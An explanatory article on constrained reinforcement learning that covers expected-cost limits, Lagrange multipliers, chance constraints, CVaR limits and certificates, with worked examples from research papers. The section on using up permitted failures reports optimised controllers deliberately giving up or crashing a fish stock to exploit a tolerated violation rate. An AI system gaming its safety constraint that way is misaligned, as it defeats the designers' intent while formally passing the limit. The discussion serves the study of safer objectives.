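# Chance constraints, CVaR limits and pessimistic cost estimates for uncertain violations

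## Limits on expected cost and what they leave unbounded

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures undesired behaviour such as collisions or rule-breaking. Training must keep the cost within a limit, which usually applies to its average. But a low average can still allow rare disasters, and designers often know the cost only roughly, so researchers have developed stricter versions of this limit. A chance constraint caps the probability that the cost is too high. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps the average cost of the worst outcomes. A pessimistic cost estimate replaces the best guess with a deliberately high figure where measurement is poor.

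### The constrained Markov decision process

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a system uses to choose its actions. An episode is one run of the policy from a starting state to a finish, such as a robot's trip across a room. Each step yields a reward and a cost, which add up over the episode to the total reward R and the total cost C. In the simulated tasks in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and a step typically costs one point if the robot is breaking a rule and nothing otherwise. The budget d, the largest cost allowed, is 25 points per episode.

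R and C differ from one episode to the next, because the starting layout changes, the surroundings respond unpredictably and the policy itself may choose at random. Each policy therefore has a whole distribution of costs. The standard formulation uses only the mean of that distribution, the expected cost E[C]:

maximise E[R] over all policies, subject to E[C] ≤ d.

This problem is a constrained Markov decision process with a limit on expected cost. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book. In 2019, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained Markov decision processes as the standard formalism for keeping systems safe while they learn. The paper accompanied OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a suite of simulated environments that report reward and cost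 separately.

### Why a limit and not a penalty

An alternative is to subtract w times the cost from the reward and train as usual. The designer must then choose w, which sets an exchange rate between task success and harm. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of weighing a pedestrian's life against battery efficiency. Even a designer who knows exactly how much safety to require cannot check before training which w will produce it. Ray and colleagues write that the system learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

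In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without dropping too low, and a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their constrained method. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to pick it in advance. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none met the target. A method that adjusts the weight during training met it for 15 of the 20 values of its own tuning parameter, though Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight.

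In some problems no such weight exists. Their toy example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, but minimising cos x + w sin x never gives it. For w below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For w above 1 it is at 0, which meets the limit with slack but makes the objective as large as possible.

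The case for a separate limit is stronger when the unwanted behavior is hard to measure. A simulator can count delivered packages automatically, but judging whether an answer was harmful may require a person. If the cost is separate from the reward, a designer can learn it from its own data and later substitute a more cautious estimate without changing the reward. Ray and colleagues add that a learned cost is more likely to carry over between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. They also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost doesn't make the system usefully safer. Unlike a penalty, a budget can express that point. A budget also helps with accountability, because anyone can test the claim that "average cost is at most 25". Relaxing the budget visibly changes the problem, whereas lowering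 a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning, as Ramirez and colleagues observe.

Critics reply that a badly designed cost function still produces an unsafe system, so constraints only move the problem of specifying human preferences from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues answer that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. That is true, but the limit is then only as good as the learned cost. Reward and cost also usually conflict, so maximising reward tends to push a policy's expected cost right up to the limit, and any underestimate of the cost then puts the policy over it.

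### How a Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit

The usual way to solve the constrained problem, and the most widely used in safe reinforcement learning according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to put an adjustable price on cost. This price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and it is never negative. Training looks for a policy that maximises

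E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

while λ itself keeps moving. The procedure is a loop:

1. Run some episodes with the current policy and average their costs.
2. Change λ by a small step size times the difference between that average and d, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.
3. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with "reward minus λ times cost" as the reward, then return to step 1.

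Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.01 and the budget is 25. The first policy ignores cost and averages 65 points of it, so λ rises by 0.4. The next averages 45, and λ rises by another 0.2. If the average later drops to 15, λ falls by 0.1 and the policy can again put more weight on reward. If λ never stops growing, it often means that no policy can meet the limit, and Ramirez and colleagues regard this as a useful diagnostic.

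At any one moment this is still a penalty with weight λ, but a theorem partly explains why it can succeed where fixed penalties fail. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that at the best value of λ, the maximum of the expression above equals the best reward attainable within the limit. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the limit. The proof uses the fact that for any two policies, there is a third that visits states and actions with frequencies that are a weighted average of theirs. Its expected reward and cost are then the same weighted average of theirs, so the curve of best reward against cost limit has no dents like those that make the penalty fail in the cosine example. The result holds almost unchanged for sufficiently flexible neural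 networks.

Knowing the right Lagrange multipliers does not always yield the right policy, however. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that moves between a central area and two outer regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and otherwise as much as possible in the centre, where it cannot stay for two steps running. Choosing between the available moves with a fair coin solves the problem. The requirements can instead be replaced by rewards, with each step in the centre earning 1 and each step in an outer region earning that region's multiplier. If both multipliers are equal and below 1, the best policy spends half its time in the centre, which leaves too little for the outer regions. If both are equal and above 1, the agent stays in one outer region forever. If they differ,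 it neglects the outer region with the lower multiplier. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward, whether or not it meets the requirements.

The method still works because the multiplier λ keeps changing. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that if λ keeps updating while the agent acts, the agent's behaviour over the long run meets the requirements and comes close to the best reward. The policy in use when the updates stop is not guaranteed to do either. In practice, λ and the policy can oscillate, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend damping the updates when that happens.

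Ray and colleagues tested two multiplier methods on 18 Safety Gym environments. Mean cost exceeded the budget by only about 2–3% as much as it did with an unconstrained algorithm, but reward fell to between a quarter and a third of that algorithm's. Multiplier methods can therefore hold mean cost near its limit, although with neural networks they don't guarantee it.

### An average within budget

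Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 points in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is (90 × 0 + 10 × 100) / 100 = 10, well within a budget of 25, yet the cost in one episode out of ten is four times the budget. Each of these episodes is a violation in the sense that matters to anyone standing near the robot, which is that the episode's own cost exceeds the budget.

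The update to the multiplier λ depends only on the gap between mean cost and budget, so it does not correct for violations in individual episodes. Here the gap is 10 − 25 = −15, the same as for a policy that costs exactly 10 points in every episode. In both cases λ falls, so training penalizes cost less, even for the policy with a 10% violation rate.

Because cost is never negative, an expected cost of at most 25 implies that no more than a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more. The bound is useless for costs just above the budget of 25. If 96 episodes cost 26 each and four cost zero, the mean is 24.96, but 96% of the episodes are violations. The limit also does not cap the severity of a violation if costs can grow large, because one episode in a thousand could cost 25,000 and the rest zero, for a mean of exactly 25.

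A limit on expected cost can make a randomized policy optimal. Without constraints, a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy with no randomness, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains. But *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, a 1989 article, proved for a broad class of problems that under K limits on average cost, an optimal policy may need to choose randomly, in at most K states. Take a single decision between a careful route, with reward 10 and cost 0, and a shortcut, with reward 20 and cost 100. Under a budget of 25, the best policy takes the shortcut a quarter of the time. Its expected reward is 12.5 and its expected cost is 25, but about a quarter of episodes cost four times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming found heavy tails in real training runs too, with several standard algorithms.

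### Random outcomes and ignorance of the cost

In the 90-and-10 example, the designer knows the cost of every episode, and the harm comes from chance. Chance constraints and CVaR limits address this by using more of the cost distribution than its mean. A designer may also not know the cost itself, and pessimistic estimates address that uncertainty. If people have labelled only a few thousand episodes, the cost of anything else comes from a cost model, a learned function that predicts how harmful a state, action or response is, and the prediction may be wrong. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, relies on a learned cost like this.

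Limiting the tail of the predicted cost does not protect against errors in the prediction. Suppose the designer rejects the 90-and-10 policy for its bad tail and adopts a new one, for which the cost model predicts 5 points in every episode. The predicted probability of exceeding 25 is zero and the predicted average of the worst tenth is 5, so the policy passes both a chance constraint and a CVaR limit. But the labels hardly covered this kind of behaviour, and the true cost is 40 points every time, so every episode is a violation even though the cost does not vary. A pessimistic estimate could have prevented this. If the data were compatible with any cost up to 45, the designer would have used 45 and rejected the policy.

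The original policy's cost is known exactly, so with, say, a million recorded episodes, the same pessimistic approach gives an upper estimate of its mean cost barely above 10. The policy passes, even though one episode in ten still costs 100 points. More data would reduce the designer's uncertainty but would not change the chance of a 100-point episode. A system with both uncertain estimates and random high-cost episodes needs a pessimistic estimate of the tail itself.

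Uncertainty about the environment can also invalidate the mathematics of the multiplier. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows a probability governing the environment only to within a range, and the policy must meet its limit even for the worst value. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues then fails, and no multiplier recovers the best attainable reward. The duality gap closes when the range shrinks to a single value. The uncertainty here is about how the environment behaves rather than what counts as harm, but data could likewise resolve it.

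### Two probabilities, δ and η

A chance constraint, P(C > d) ≤ δ, limits the probability that the cost C exceeds the budget d to a tolerated violation probability δ. With δ = 0.05, up to one episode in twenty may exceed the budget. A designer cannot observe P(C > d) directly and has to estimate it from a sample. The error probability of the guarantee, η, is the chance that a misleading sample results in a certificate for a policy that violates the constraint.

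Mestres and colleagues use a chance constraint that requires a robot to stay within a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Their theorem about training has a separate error probability, because each policy update relies on a finite number of sampled episodes. The number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of the inverse error probability, but the risk of error adds up over successive updates.

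In a simple acceptance test, reducing δ takes many more episodes than reducing η by the same factor. Suppose a designer approves a policy only if it completes 90 independent test episodes without a violation. A policy that violates its budget in 5% of episodes passes with probability 0.95⁹⁰, just under 1%, and a worse policy passes even less often. The test therefore certifies δ = 0.05 with η = 0.01. Reducing η tenfold, to 0.001, takes 135 clean episodes, while reducing δ tenfold instead, to 0.005, takes 919.

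A violation that δ allows affects one episode, whereas an error that η allows affects the whole deployment, because the policy breaks its limit for as long as it runs. Before the test, the probability that the designer will approve the policy and that a given later episode will then contain a violation is at most δ + η. If δ is one in a million and η is 1%, this bound is about 1%, almost all of it from η.

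## Limits on the probability of a violation

With δ = 0.05, the chance constraint P(C > d) ≤ δ rejects the earlier policy that costs 100 points in one episode out of ten. When the danger is a forbidden state, such as a fall, the constraint limits the probability that the system leaves a safe set of states at any point in the episode. Both forms ignore the size of a violation, so an episode that costs 26 counts the same as one that costs 26,000.

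The idea comes from stochastic programming, a branch of optimisation in which some of the data are random. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper set it out in a 1959 article, *Chance-Constrained Programming*. For example, a manufacturer that cannot hold enough stock for every possible level of demand can plan to meet demand with a stated probability.

### Risk per step and risk per episode

A designer can limit the probability of a violation at each step, with an individual chance constraint, or over the whole episode, with a joint one. The difference can be large in long episodes. If each of 1,000 independent steps carries a 0.1% risk, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Without independence, it can range from 0.1%, if a few episodes have a violation at every step and the rest have none, to 100%, if every episode has exactly one violation, at a random step.

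In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues argue that a joint limit is generally more meaningful for tasks of fixed length. Individual limits remain popular for systems that run indefinitely. Under mild assumptions, such a system is certain to leave its safe set eventually, so no joint limit could hold.

The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, links the risk at each step to the risk over a whole episode. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on one another. A designer who tolerates a 5% risk over 1,000 steps can therefore allow each step a risk of 0.005%. If the steps are independent, the true risk is then 4.9%, so the bound is nearly tight. It is much looser when violations last for many steps. If a robot leaves its safe set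 for 50 steps, that is one violation, but all 50 steps count toward the sum. If every violation lasts that long, keeping the sum below 5% means that fewer than one episode in a thousand can contain a violation.

The union bound also converts a chance constraint into the kind of limit that the previous section described, in this case a limit of δ on the expected number of unsafe steps. Any policy that meets this limit also meets the joint chance constraint, and the usual multiplier methods apply. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for sufficiently flexible policies the substitution sacrifices at most δ times the Lagrange multiplier on the fraction of safe steps. The loss is small when δ is small, unless the limit is so hard to meet that the multiplier becomes large.

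Schmid and colleagues used simulations to measure the loss from relying on the union bound. Their controllers minimise an operating expense, which acts as a negative reward and is separate from the cost C. In one task, the positions with the lowest expense were all unsafe, and a vehicle had to avoid them throughout with probability at least 60%. The expense was 4,122 with the exact method and 5,822 with a method that used the union bound. The gap closes as the required safety approaches 100%, provided that perfect safety is attainable.

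Penalising the sum can also favour the wrong policy. Suppose that in a three-step task one policy has a 10% risk of leaving the safe set at the first step and then stays outside, while another has a 20% risk at the last step only. The probabilities of being outside at each step sum to 0.3 for the first policy and 0.2 for the second. If the two are otherwise equally good, the method picks the second, which is more likely to leave the safe set, however high the penalty.

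### Optimising a yes-or-no outcome

Training improves a policy through small changes, but the violation indicator, which is 1 if C > d and 0 otherwise, gives little guidance about which changes help. With d = 25, the indicator stays at 1 when an episode's cost falls from 2,600 to 30, but drops to 0 when the cost falls from 26 to 25.

Chance constraints also lack convexity, the property that any blend of two acceptable plans is itself acceptable. Suppose ten weather conditions are equally likely. Plan A costs 60 in the first condition, and plan B costs 60 in the second. Each costs nothing in the other nine, so each exceeds a budget of 25 with probability 10%. If costs change in proportion to the plan, a plan halfway between A and B costs 30 in each of the first two conditions and exceeds the budget with probability 20%. All three plans have a mean cost of 6, so a limit on expected cost would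 allow all three or none.

One remedy replaces the indicator with a convex function that is never smaller. Arkadi Nemirovski and Alexander Shapiro studied such substitutes in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (2007). A simple one uses the fact that, for any positive number t,

P(C > d) ≤ E[max(0, 1 + (C − d)/t)].

If the right-hand side is at most δ for some t, the chance constraint holds. Choosing the best t turns this condition into a limit on CVaR, which is a conservative substitute for the chance constraint. For the policy that costs 100 in a tenth of episodes and nothing otherwise, the best choice is t = 25, which gives a bound of 40% on a true probability of 10%. If the bad episodes cost 30 instead of 100, the bound falls to 12%. Making violations milder therefore helps a policy meet the substitute constraint, but the substitute can reject policies that satisfy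 the original one. With a neural network, the training problem is still not convex, but the smoother function has a usable slope. Cantelli's inequality gives another bound from the mean and variance alone.

A second remedy keeps the constraint exact by adding a variable to the state. Schmid and colleagues use a flag that equals 1 until the system first leaves its safe set and 0 afterwards. The flag's expected final value is the probability of a safe episode, so a bonus of λ for finishing with the flag at 1 can be treated as an ordinary reward. For a given λ, they find the best policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, then search for the smallest λ that gives the required safety. They proved that an optimal controller needs to randomise only once, at the start, between at most two fixed policies. When the constraint concerns an accumulated cost, the remaining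 budget can replace the flag. However, dynamic programming usually needs a grid of states, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Policy gradients avoid the grid. Although each episode's outcome is yes or no, the probability of a safe episode changes smoothly with the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions. If G is 1 for an episode that is safe throughout and 0 otherwise, the gradient of that probability with respect to the policy's parameters is

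E[G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action taken at step t. Following this gradient makes the actions in safe episodes more likely. Chen and colleagues derived it in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022); earlier work had relied on lower bounds or approximations. The estimate from a single episode is zero unless every step was safe, so a policy that almost always fails learns almost nothing.

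Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced G at each step before the first violation with a learned estimate of the probability of staying safe from that step on. An episode that fails at step 900 can therefore still inform the choice of earlier actions. They proved that the new weights vary less than the old ones, but did not prove this for the complete gradient estimate.

### Certificates, fresh trajectories and "unresolved"

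A trained policy must still be shown to meet the limit. Testing every candidate separately wastes data, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of states. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) show how to test them all with one set of samples. Their certificate is an upper bound on a policy's violation probability. It is based on a Bellman recursion, which calculates a quantity for each state from the values of that quantity in the possible next states.

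One of their experiments concerns a battery on a standard 14-node model of a power grid. The cost measures overloaded lines, and each step counts for 0.85 times as much as the one before. The total may exceed 0.30 with probability at most 15%. The method proceeds as follows:

1. Cut the episode off after 48 steps. Everything later can add at most 0.005, so the budget falls to 0.295.
2. Divide the budget into units of 0.0015, rounding it down to 196 units and rounding each step's cost up. Any error then makes the test stricter.
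3. Build a table with an entry for each combination of state, remaining units and step. After the last step, an entry is 1 if the budget is overdrawn and 0 otherwise. Each earlier entry is the average of the entries that could come next, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Estimate those probabilities by sampling each pair of state and action many times from a simulator. In every average, use the least favourable probabilities that are statistically compatible with the samples.
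5. Among the policies whose upper bound is below the limit by a small margin, return the one with the highest estimated reward. If there is none, return "unresolved".

With high probability, the compatible ranges in step 4 contain the true probabilities for all pairs at once. When they do, the bounds hold for every policy, so a designer can search through the candidates after seeing the data without invalidating the certificate.

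The grid model has 880 state-action pairs. With up to 1,000 samples per pair, all 60 trials of the certificate method ended unresolved. With 1,500, all but one trial returned a policy, and with 5,000, every trial found the best of the 145 candidates. Lu and Yi compared this method with a limit on expected cost strict enough to guarantee the same chance constraint, which required a mean cost of at most 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. The expected-cost limit returned no policy with 10,000 or fewer samples per pair. With perfect knowledge of the grid, it would reach a return of 4.455, compared with 4.464 for the best candidate. The difference was larger in a synthetic task with eight decisions, where the certificate method reached 4.40 and the expected-cost limit reached 3.91 with eight million samples per pair.

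Their second algorithm trains by policy gradient and needs no model of the environment. Its guarantee comes from a test on trajectories not used in training. The training trajectories would give too low an estimate of the violation rate, because the algorithm optimized the policy on them. The test accepts the policy only if the observed violation rate plus ρ/2 is at most δ, where ρ is a chosen margin. For a single constraint, the test needs 2 ln(2/η)/ρ² trajectories to keep the guarantee's error probability at η.

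In the synthetic task, δ was 0.13, η was 0.05 and ρ was 0.0035, which required 602,267 trajectories. The observed violation rate was 12.62%, the adjusted figure was 12.79%, and the policy passed. Its true rate was 12.60%. Training had used 168 million trajectories.

If the result is "unresolved", the policy may break the limit, or it may meet it too narrowly for the data to confirm. Either way, the designer has no certificate and should not deploy the policy. Testing candidates until one passes would raise the error probability, so the designer would have to divide η among the tests, again using the union bound.

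Halving the margin quadruples the required number of trajectories. The test is practical at δ = 0.13. With δ and ρ at one in a million, it would need about seven trillion trajectories, whereas a test that passes only if no violations occur, like the one in the previous section, would need about three million.

The first algorithm's tables require a finite and fairly small set of states. Its guarantee also assumes a solver that can find a near-optimal certified policy, which may be hard to compute.

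### A humanoid and a drone

A humanoid robot has too many states for such tables. Mestres and colleagues instead trained neural-network policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone entirely in simulation, then ran them on the real machines without further training. In each round, the method computes the update that PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, would make for reward alone. The method applies that update if the estimated constraint allows it, and otherwise applies the closest update that the constraint allows.

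The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl. While walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, limit its tilt and keep its centre of pressure within the area supported by its feet. While squatting, its base had to stay above 0.4 metres, and while crawling, its base and head had to stay below 0.2 metres. The drone had to fly to a target that moved every five seconds while keeping 0.1 metres away from the arena's boundary and from obstacles, some of which flew towards it.

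Mestres and colleagues found that the yes-or-no form of the constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal was sparse. They therefore trained on a cost per step derived from the union bound. For the drone, with δ = 0.05 and 1,000 steps per episode, the allowed probability of a violation was 0.005% per step. For the humanoid, with δ = 0.1 and 500 steps, it was 0.02%. An unsafe step added almost one point to the cost, and a safe step subtracted a small amount that grew with the distance from danger.

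In simulation, the walking policy violated its limits far less often than ordinary PPO and eventually earned comparable reward. For squatting, the method was safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and performed very similarly. It was also safer than constrained policy optimisation and performed better. The drone kept a low violation rate throughout training and earned a return comparable to that of PPO with safety penalties, which collided or strayed more often. Raising those penalties made PPO's training unstable. On hardware, the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed within the arena.

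These results are good evidence that the method reduces violations, but they do not establish that the violation probability is below δ. To improve performance, Mestres and colleagues weighted each step 1% less than the one before, so a violation at the end of a 500-step episode counted less than 1% as much as one at the start. Under their formula, this discounting multiplies the guaranteed bound by a factor that grows with the length of the episode. For the humanoid the factor is about 30, so a limit of 0.1 becomes a bound of 3, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. They acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and that the experiments did not meet the theorems' conditions on step size and number of episodes. A test on fresh episodes, like Lu and Yi's, could certify that the violation probability is below δ in the simulator, but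 not on the physical robot.

### Using up the permitted failures

A policy can provably satisfy its chance constraint and still behave in ways its designer never wanted. The constraint allows up to a share δ of episodes to fail, and if failure carries little penalty, the optimal policy will fail on purpose. In the 2023 paper, Schmid and colleagues computed a policy for catching as much fish as possible over 100 periods. The constraint required at least a 75% probability that the stock stayed above 13 units throughout. Below that level, the stock almost never recovers. When the stock was already in danger, the optimal policy tried to catch whatever remained. With a penalty for every period below the threshold, the policy instead waited until near the end and then deliberately crashed the population.

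*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) isolates the problem in a one-step example. A controller can either give up, which incurs no expense and always fails, or try, which incurs an expense of 1 and succeeds half the time. The constraint requires success with probability at least 25%, so δ is 0.75.

If the controller tries with probability p, its success probability is p/2 and its expected expense is p. The lowest value of p that meets the constraint is 0.5. The controller then gives up in half of all runs and fails by bad luck in another quarter. Trying every time would double the success rate to 50%, but it is worse under the standard objective because it doubles the expected expense. Each successful run has an expense of 1 under either policy, so giving up in other runs does not reduce it.

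The same behaviour appeared in simulations of a wheeled robot that had to achieve a 60% success rate at reaching a target within 15 steps without entering an unsafe area. The quantity to be minimised was the total speed the robot used. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs in four environments for the standard controller and for one that optimises successful runs only, both computed by dynamic programming.

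| Environment | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, success-only | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, success-only | All runs, standard | All runs, success-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 | 9.84 | 12.53 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 | 8.47 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 | 5.85 | 5.93 |

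The standard controller's failed runs used less than one unit, because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point. These runs lowered the overall average and offset the long, cautious routes in the others. In the environment with a slit, relaxing the required success rate only increased the number of robots that stayed put. The standard controller's successful runs used no less than before.

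The remedy is to leave the expense of failed runs out of the objective. Schmid and colleagues give as an example the battery use of a crashed quadcopter, which no longer matters to anyone. Simply deleting failed runs would create a new incentive, however: whenever a run became expensive, the controller could improve its score by crashing. They therefore let the optimiser assign each run a weight a between 0 and 1, and solve

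minimise E[a × expense], subject to E[a × S] ≥ 1 − δ,

where S is 1 for a safe run and 0 for a failed one. The best weights are zero for failed runs and also for safe runs whose expense passes a certain threshold. A crash then no longer helps, because an expensive run is out of the calculation whether it crashes or not. To apply the threshold, the controller has to keep track of its accumulated expense as an extra state variable.

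In the one-step example, this removes the incentive to give up without creating one to try. A policy that always tries succeeds in half of its runs, and each run has a weight of ½, so the objective and the constraint both equal 0.25. A policy that tries half the time succeeds in a quarter of its runs, each with full weight, and gets the same scores. Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation to find the safest of the tied policies, but as written it adds up the same weighted runs, so both policies score 0.25 again. Maximising the unweighted probability of success would select the policy that always tries. Schmid and colleagues found no measurable ties in their larger simulations.

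There the remedy reduced the cost of successful runs by between 1% and 24%, but the gain depended on near-exact optimisation. When the researchers instead trained the success-only controller by reinforcement learning, its successful runs had a higher cost than the standard controller's in three of the four environments. In the environment with a slit, the learned policy never found the shortcut.

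Whether the remedy suits an application depends on what counts as a failure. If violations are reversible, as when an office reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C, Schmid and colleagues have little concern about accepting some of them in exchange for savings. In the robot simulations, "failure" covered both entering an unsafe area and missing the target. The standard controller failed mostly by staying near the start, whereas the success-only controller failed during risky manoeuvres beside obstacles. At the same 60% success rate, the remedy therefore replaced missed targets with collisions. A designer who considers a collision worse than a missed target would need a separate, stricter limit on collisions.

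## Limits on the severity of the worst outcomes

Suppose policy A has a cost of 30 points in 5% of episodes, policy B has a cost of 400 points in 5% of episodes, and both have zero cost otherwise. With a budget of 25, each has a violation probability of 5%, so both satisfy a chance constraint with δ = 0.1. Both also satisfy a limit on expected cost, since their means are 1.5 and 20. Distinguishing them requires a measure that depends on how high the cost is in the bad episodes.

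### VaR, CVaR and a formula for both

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest number that the cost exceeds with probability at most α. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. With α = 0.1, both policies have a VaR of 0, because only 5% of each policy's episodes cost more than 0. The worst tenth of policy A's episodes consists of the 5% that cost 30 and another 5% that cost nothing, so its CVaR is 15. Policy B's CVaR is 200. A CVaR limit of 25 therefore allows policy A but rules out policy B.

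Both measures come from finance, where writers often quote 1 − α instead, so that "95% CVaR" means the average of the worst 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that

CVaR = minimum over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/α }.

The best ν is the VaR. Raising ν by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by the same amount times P(C > ν)/α. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of episodes cost more than ν, and stops falling once the fraction has dropped to α. At that point the formula gives the VaR plus the average excess over it in the worst fraction α of episodes, which equals the average cost of those episodes. For policy A, ν = 0 gives 0 + 0.05 × 30/0.1 = 15, while ν = 10 gives 20 and ν = 30 gives 30.

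For a fixed ν, the formula contains only an ordinary expectation, so an optimiser can adjust ν and the policy together without first computing where the tail begins. The training algorithms in the next section rely on this.

Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed that costs vary smoothly, with no single value having positive probability. Costs that count broken rules violate this assumption. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that the formula still gives the average of the worst fraction α, but that a common shortcut, averaging all episodes that cost at least the VaR, does not. For policy A, the shortcut averages every episode and gives 1.5. Averaging only the episodes that cost more than the VaR gives 30, which is also wrong.

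Acerbi and Tasche also showed that CVaR changes continuously with α. As α falls from 1 to 0.05, Policy A's CVaR rises gradually from 1.5 to 30 and then stays there, but its VaR jumps from 0 to 30 as α drops below 0.05. At exactly 0.05, a VaR estimated from recorded episodes would keep switching between 0 and 30 no matter how many episodes the designer collected, while the average of the worst 5% would settle at 30.

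### Why a CVaR limit implies a chance constraint

If CVaR is at most d, then the probability of a violation is at most α. If that probability were higher, more than a fraction α of episodes would cost more than d. Every episode in the worst fraction α would then cost more than d, and so would their average, which contradicts the limit. The converse is false, since policy B has a violation probability of 5% but a CVaR of eight times the budget.

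The substitute constraint in the previous section is also a CVaR limit, with α = δ. It required E[max(0, 1 + (C − d)/t)] ≤ δ for some positive t. Writing ν for d − t and rearranging gives ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/δ ≤ d.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that the chance constraint is the same as a limit of d on VaR. They use a limit based on Cantelli's inequality, which is stricter than both the chance constraint and the CVaR limit. It requires μ ≤ d and σ²/(σ² + (d − μ)²) ≤ α, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the cost. The three limits can be compared on policies that cost 30 in some share of episodes and nothing otherwise, again with d = 25 and α = 0.1. At a share of 9%, the policy meets the chance constraint but violates the CVaR limit, with a CVaR of 27. At 8%, its CVaR is 24, so it meets both, but it fails the Cantelli limit because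 the bound on its violation probability is 11.5%. The bound is higher than the actual 8% because it has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance, including worse ones.

A CVaR limit also restricts costs far above the budget. At most 2.5% of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more, because a larger share would push the average of the worst tenth above 25 even if the rest of that tenth had zero cost. A limit of 25 on the mean over all episodes would allow up to 25%.

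### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. Stated for costs, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one cost is never higher than another, its risk is no higher either.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every cost adds the same amount to the risk.
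- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of a total is at most the sum of the risks of its parts.

VaR is not subadditive, which means the VaR of a total cost can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Acerbi and Tasche's example is a pair of risky bonds that never default together, but the same can happen with a robot that has two hazards. Suppose the robot breaks equipment in 6% of episodes and spills a chemical in another 6%, and each accident has a cost of 100. With α = 0.1, each hazard has a VaR of 0, but the total has a VaR of 100 because 12% of episodes contain an accident. A designer who checked the VaR of each hazard separately would see no risk in either. The CVaR is 60 for each hazard and 100 for the total, which is less than the sum of 120.

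The variational formula gives a short proof that CVaR is subadditive. Let ν₁ and ν₂ minimize the formula for two costs C₁ and C₂. The excess of C₁ + C₂ over ν₁ + ν₂ is at most the sum of their separate excesses over ν₁ and ν₂. Putting ν₁ + ν₂ into the formula for the total therefore gives at most the sum of the two CVaRs, and the minimum is no higher. A designer can therefore split a budget of 25 into limits of 12.5 on two separate hazards, and the total will meet the original limit.

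Subadditivity and homogeneity make CVaR convex, so it avoids the problem with blended plans described in the previous section. Each original plan had a cost of 60 in one of ten equally likely weather conditions, and the blend had a cost of 30 in two of them. At α = 0.1, blending raises VaR from 0 to 30 but lowers CVaR from 60 to 30.

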